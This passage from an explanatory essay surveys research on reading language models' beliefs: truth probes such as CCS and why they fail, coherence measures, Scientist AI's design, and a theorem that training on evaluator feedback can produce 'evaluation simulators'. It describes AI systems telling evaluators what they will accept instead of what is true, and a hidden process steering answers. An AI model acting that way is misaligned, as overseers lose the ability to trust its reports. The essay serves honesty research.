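Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on Meta's LLaMA 30B with short factual statements and their negations. The probes had very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. That is also the lowest possible score, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout barely changes the loss, so testers count whichever labeling is more accurate.

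The probes had mostly learned to detect negation. In the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without "not" and 0.035 for sentences with it, although about half the sentences in each group were true. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by standardising the activations of each group separately, but that did not work here. In an earlier layer, where the averages were 0.389 and 0.601, the probe had found some other feature that predicted truth no better.

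A better adjustment might hide the negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann see a deeper problem. A probe could give a statement the probability that it is true and widely believed, and give its negation the probability that the original statement is false or not widely believed. Exactly one of these must hold, so their probabilities add up to 1. The same construction works with any other property in place of "widely believed".

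Farquhar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), Farquhar's team proved that for any CCS probe there is an arbitrary probe with identical loss. This can happen because both terms in the loss formula stay the same if p⁺ and p⁻ change places, so a tester could swap the two outputs for any selection of pairs without changing the loss. For example, a probe that was right about everything would have the same loss as one that got every geography answer backwards and was right about everything else.

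That argument is about which probes the loss can rule out, and a simple probe may be unable to represent such an odd pattern. But Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, and unsupervised probes failed to find knowledge when truth was not the most salient feature of the text. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found what the model believes.

Labeling the training statements as true or false doesn't remove the difficulty. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on such statements, the last-layer probe was 83% accurate on scientific facts from outside its training set but only 41% accurate on negated ones, which is worse than guessing. When they added the original scientific facts and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated scientific facts rose to between 53% and 60%, depending on the layer.

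*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that models represent factual truth in early layers, but that this representation separates from features such as negation only in the middle layers. Levinstein and Herrmann used only late layers, so their choice of layers may explain part of their negative result.

Schouten and colleagues also developed a variant of CCS that trains more reliably. It looks for a boundary in activation space across which a statement and its negation are mirror images. On science questions with supporting statements, this variant was up to 87% accurate in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 96% for a probe trained on labelled answers. So a method based on consistency can find the truth on some material, but researchers still need known answers to check whether it has.

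### Adding more events and more probes

Conjunctions and disjunctions provide a stricter test than negations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes for truthfulness in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 generalised to statements joined by "and" and by "or". They did less well with "or" on classes of animals, symbols of chemical elements and translations from Spanish.

A probe can classify statements correctly and still be incoherent. If "A" and "A and B" were both true, a probe that gave them 0.6 and 0.9 would classify both correctly but break the conjunction rule. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* also found that probe performance could fall to chance when judging a statement required counting over a list of more than two items. The machine part's probability of failure depends on three faults, so a probe might have trouble with it even if it worked well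 on simple facts.

*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) proposes training probes to be coherent across any number of related events. It would replace the consistency term of CCS with L\*, the distance from the probes' outputs to the nearest coherent set of probabilities. Hess and Levine would train a separate probe on each of several layers and describe each event in several ways.

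For example, suppose a probe gives 0.70 to "the part will fail" and 0.35, 0.09 and 0.02 to failure with a worn bearing, a cracked housing and a blocked inlet. The nearest coherent set, measured by squared differences, is 0.64, 0.41, 0.15 and 0.08. Each number moves by 0.06, so L\* is 4 × 0.06², or 0.0144.

Including a partition, a set of statements of which exactly one is true, would expose a probe that only detects negation. Such a probe would give 1 to each of "the bearing is worn", "the housing is cracked" and "the inlet is blocked", so the total would be 3 instead of 1. CCS cannot catch this error because it compares each statement only with its own negation.

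Hess and Levine suggest that any beliefs a model has come from a bundle of internal heuristics, and that each probe represents one of them. If L\* is close to zero, the heuristics mostly agree, and we might say the model has beliefs about the events. These beliefs can be uncertain, as when every probe gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. If L\* stays large after training, the model may have no beliefs about the events, or the probes may have missed the right heuristics.

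This is one of the few proposals in which the measurement could indicate that a model has no belief. But the two explanations of a large L\* are hard to separate. If a tester tried more layers, more flexible probes and new descriptions and still found no coherent reading, the failure would be more convincing. The wider search would also make a false success more likely, because a flexible enough probe can produce coherent numbers from almost any activations. A tester should therefore measure L\* on events left out of the training.

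L\* could be small even if the probes had found someone else's beliefs rather than the model's. For example, the inspection log might include the views of an engineer who thinks failure is very likely and whose judgments about the faults fit that opinion. A probe that tracked the engineer's views would be coherent over every event, even if the model disagreed.

The merged probabilities also depend on how the tester measures distance. If two probes give the same event probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50, one of the distances Hess and Levine discuss produces the ordinary average, 0.745. Another results in averaging the log-odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers and produces about 0.91.

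### Truth directions that move with the surrounding text

Many truth probes correspond to a direction in a model's activation space. The further a statement's activations lie in that direction, the higher the probability of truth the probe assigns it. Schouten and colleagues tested whether the surrounding text affects these probabilities the way evidence should.

In one of their items, the first statement is that four children are playing in some water, and the claim being tested is that the children are wet. The researchers compared the probe's reading of the claim with and without the first statement. They also replaced that statement with an unrelated one or with random characters, neither of which should affect the reading.

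Relevant statements usually moved the readings in the right direction. On science questions, the most accurate probe trained without supporting statements gave an average reading of 0.50 for claims presented alone. The average rose to 0.78 after statements that supported the claim and fell to 0.24 after statements that contradicted it.

For many of the probes trained without supporting statements, random characters or an unrelated statement changed the reading about as much as the relevant statement did. For probes trained with supporting statements, irrelevant text changed it roughly 0.4 to 0.8 times as much. These figures are from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the 13-billion-parameter version was not consistently better.

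A tester who used a probe to read conditional probabilities would have to allow for the effect of irrelevant text. The model's stated probability of failure is 0.7 if the bearing is worn and 0.3 if the housing is cracked, a difference of 0.4. If the probe behaved like those in the study, an irrelevant sentence could move its reading by 0.16 to 0.32. A residual calculated from probe readings could then be large just because the conditional questions contained extra words.

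*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that telling a model to judge whether statements are correct also changes the directions that probes find and how well they transfer between tasks.

Sensitivity to context is sometimes reasonable, since a good reasoner changes its mind when it receives evidence. Schouten and colleagues distinguish two reasonable ways to treat a statement in the prompt. A model can take it as given or rely on its own estimate of whether it is true. Training to follow instructions made taking the statement as given more common in the later layers of the open model OLMo 7B. The truth direction in such a model may therefore partly represent what is true according to the conversation.

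Schouten and colleagues also found evidence that Llama 2 13B uses these directions when it draws conclusions. When they altered the model's activations to move supporting statements towards "false", the readings for claims that followed from those statements fell by up to about ten percentage points. However, the effect was modest, and they measured it with the same direction that they had altered.

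### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation applies the same idea to a model's predictions instead of its activations. The method starts with a set of unlabelled examples, such as claims that could be true or false, and searches for the labels that the model finds most predictable from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) writes this quantity, called mutual predictability, as:

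Σ log₂ P(label n | all the other labelled examples)

A labelling scores well if the model can predict each example's label from all the other labelled examples. By itself, this scoring formula also favours simple patterns unrelated to truth, such as labelling every claim true.

Mutual predictability differs from the joint probability the model gives to the whole labelling, which a tester would calculate by predicting each label only from the ones before it. Suppose the model gives the chosen label for each of two claims a probability of 0.5 by itself and 0.9 once it sees the other's label. The joint probability is 0.5 × 0.9, whose base-2 logarithm is about −1.15. Mutual predictability is 2 × log₂ 0.9, or about −0.30. It is higher because it counts the connection between the claims in both directions, so two mistakes that support each other can score very high. *Self-Improvement as Coherence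 Optimization* reports that the two measures are close when there are enough examples that more would add little to the predictions.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which introduced the method, includes a test designed to make it fail. The researchers imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model which poem in each pair was better. The method did no better than chance, because nothing led the model to connect a poem's quality with the sun. By contrast, the paper presents predicting an author's gender from a blog as a task at which such models are far better than people, but weak human labels and commercial training both failed to bring out their full ability.

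The poem test shows that the method recovers concepts that are already salient in the model. Farquhar and colleagues found the same limitation in probes. If "what an expert would say" is more salient in a model than "what is true", the most predictable labels may reflect the expert's view instead of the truth.

For the machine part, the method would also be too coarse. It assigns labels such as "true" and "false", so it could indicate whether the model's probability that the part will fail is above or below one half, but it could not recover 0.70 or 0.46. A single uncertain claim would also have little effect on the labels for a large set. If the method labelled the claim false, the label might reflect the model's detailed view of the faults or only the pattern of the other examples.

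### Scientist AI's two routes

LawZero's Scientist AI would be designed so that its overall and detailed answers agree. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network called the Predictor, which estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language. The Predictor can answer a question directly, or a second component, the Explainer, can propose hidden facts that bear on the question. The Predictor then judges whether those facts are true, and the system averages its answers over the possibilities. Bengio and colleagues expect the direct route to be fast but potentially incoherent.

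Their training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed starting distribution and a fixed body of data. They require a training objective that is zero if all of the Predictor's answers equal the posterior and positive otherwise. This requirement fixes where the minimum lies, but many formulas could meet it.

The posterior is a single probability function, so a Predictor that reached the minimum loss would give the same answer by both routes. Potash tested current models for this agreement because the law of total probability requires it. Bengio and colleagues intend the training objective to penalise inconsistent probabilities among the hidden facts in an explanation, so that an explanation that sounded plausible but did not support its conclusion would raise the loss.

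They do not expect a real Predictor to match a consistent distribution exactly, so the choice of route could still matter. The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.30 if the system withholds the answer. If it releases the answer, the direct route gives a probability of 0.70 and the averaged route gives 0.46. The log-odds rise by 1.69 with the direct route and by 0.69 with the averaged route. If the threshold is 1, the system would withhold the answer using the direct route but release it using the averaged one.

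The design also addresses the objection that a consistent probe may track popular opinion instead of truth. Bengio and colleagues would record most text as a claim by a source, in the form "this author wrote that X". The statement "X" would be a separate hidden fact, which the Explainer would have to consider whenever a source had asserted X. They argue that hidden facts would come to represent the truth because one fact can explain many reports. For example, if a compound has a certain property, that fact explains what many independent papers say about it. They describe this as a premise that developers must test.

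In this proposal, an honest Predictor is one whose answers approximate the posterior and do not serve any goal. The direct and averaged answers are both estimates of that posterior, which depends on the starting distribution and the data, whatever the network believes. Developers can therefore ask which answer is closer to the posterior without deciding which one the network believes. This is an advantage, but calculating the exact posterior usually takes too much computation, so they would often be unable to check.

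Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The network could contain information that it cannot express in statements, or a hidden process that gives coherent explanations while steering important answers. They argue that such a process would need coordinated errors across many questions to cause serious harm, and that training would be unlikely to produce these by accident. Even if they are right, their argument does not rule out an ordinary contradiction about a single machine part.

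### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues state ARC's problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which show how the facts in an environment affect one another, what an agent can observe when it decides, and what earns it a reward. One diagram represents the real environment, and another represents the agent's beliefs about it. An answer is truthful if it is correct in the real environment, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's beliefs, given what the agent has observed.

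Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent observes enough to identify the right answer and is sufficiently capable, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Developers who can recognise true answers can therefore encourage honesty by rewarding them.

The difficulty comes from questions they cannot check. Friedl and colleagues consider an evaluator, who may be a person, that rewards an agent for matching the evaluator's own best guess. They call an agent an evaluation simulator if it reports what the evaluator would conclude. Two of their theorems describe when this happens:

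- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator. "Robustly capable" means that the agent chooses the best policy even after any change in the environment.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training situations.

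The code checker example shows the main idea of the second result, the impossibility theorem. An agent that reports faults and one that predicts the engineer's labels earn the same reward during training, so a strategy that chooses between them only by reward could produce either.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that this kind of training cannot guarantee honesty, but not that a dishonest agent is likely. Real training may favour some solutions over others, and the theorem does not cover a process that reliably favours honest ones. It also does not rule out methods that examine the inside of a model, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using to provide feedback.

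Several assumptions make the mathematical problem simpler than the real one. The developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, every question refers clearly to one of those variables, and the agent is never wrong about what it observes. The agent also gives a single best guess, such as "the sun is shining", instead of a probability. Relaxing these assumptions would probably make elicitation harder, because developers would also have to work out what the agent's concepts mean.

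Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI. Whether they do depends on how developers train those systems. Bengio and colleagues do not plan to reward Scientist AI's Predictor for satisfying a judge, so the theorem seems relevant mainly if mistaken records in the training data have the same effect as the judge.

### If there is no single model of the world

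The theorem's definition of honesty assumes that one causal model represents all of an agent's beliefs. A causal model produces one probability function, and no probability function gives all seven answers about the machine part. So unless some of the answers misreport the language model's beliefs, there is no single causal model to compare them with.

The definition then does not classify the statement "The part will fail", because that is the best guess if the probability of failure is 0.70 but not if it is 0.46.

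The argument about training holds even if a language model has no single model of the world. It rests on a lemma showing that an agent can learn the wrong goal if two goals reward the same behaviour in training, and the lemma does not require the agent to have coherent beliefs. A language model with no settled opinion about a machine part could still learn to say whatever its evaluator would accept.

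The formal theorem, however, concerns an ideal agent. Friedl and colleagues rely on an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that as an agent approaches perfect adaptability, its beliefs approach the true causal structure of its environment. An agent whose choices were affected by persistent contradictions would fall short of that ideal. The theorem is therefore better read as a warning about evaluators' feedback than as a description of today's models.

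Developers can also keep part of ARC's goal. They can still want each answer to depend on the model's evidence and not on what a judge would accept, and they can ask for this separately for the overall risk and for each fault. They could test for it by giving the model evidence that the judge cannot see or interpret, then checking whether the answers change as they should. But they could not demand the single probability of failure that the model believes, because there may be no such number.

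Contradictions between a model's overall and detailed judgements matter least in the cases where ARC's problem of finding out what a model knows is most urgent. If a model has found a serious fault in a program and represents it clearly, both judgements are likely to be that the program is unsafe.

### Whether a probe could settle the matter

Even a good probe may not show whether the model really believes 0.70 or 0.46, because a probe is another readout, and the person who builds it has to make choices that can affect the result.

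Even reading one number from a probe can involve a correction. Schouten and colleagues combine the probe's outputs for a statement (p⁺) and its negation (p⁻) as ½(1 + p⁺ − p⁻). If the outputs are 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to 1.3, the formula gives 0.55 for the statement and 0.45 for its negation. The results always add up to 1, and they match those of a least-squares correction that weights both outputs equally. A tester who sees only the results therefore can't tell whether the original outputs were inconsistent.

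A probe's output also depends on what the probe was trained to predict. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are very accurate, but they are not the uncle's beliefs. Similarly, if researchers trained a probe on records of which parts later failed, it would learn to give whatever number best predicted failure. A reading of 0.46 might then show only that the activations contained enough information to work out the right risk. A probe trained to predict the model's own stated answers would be more likely to return 0.70.

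The reading can also depend on the layer and the wording of the prompt. One layer might give 0.70 and a later one 0.46, and both readings might change after a question about the faults. A tester who picked the layer that agreed with the detailed answers would be assuming that the model believes those answers, which is what the test was meant to find out.

Changing the model's activations would be more informative than only reading them. Researchers could first train a probe for each fault on other inspection logs, and check it on negations, partitions and irrelevant text. They could then alter the activations to move 0.1 of probability from a worn bearing to a cracked housing, and ask the model directly how likely the part is to fail. Given the model's conditional answers, its answer should fall by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 4 percentage points.

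If the direct answer fell by about that much, the model would be using its representation of the faults to judge the overall risk, and some later step would have to produce the gap between 0.70 and 0.46. If the answers about the faults changed but the direct answer did not, the overall judgement would seem to have a separate source. The model would then have two representations that bear on the same question, and a probe could read both accurately without showing that either was the belief.
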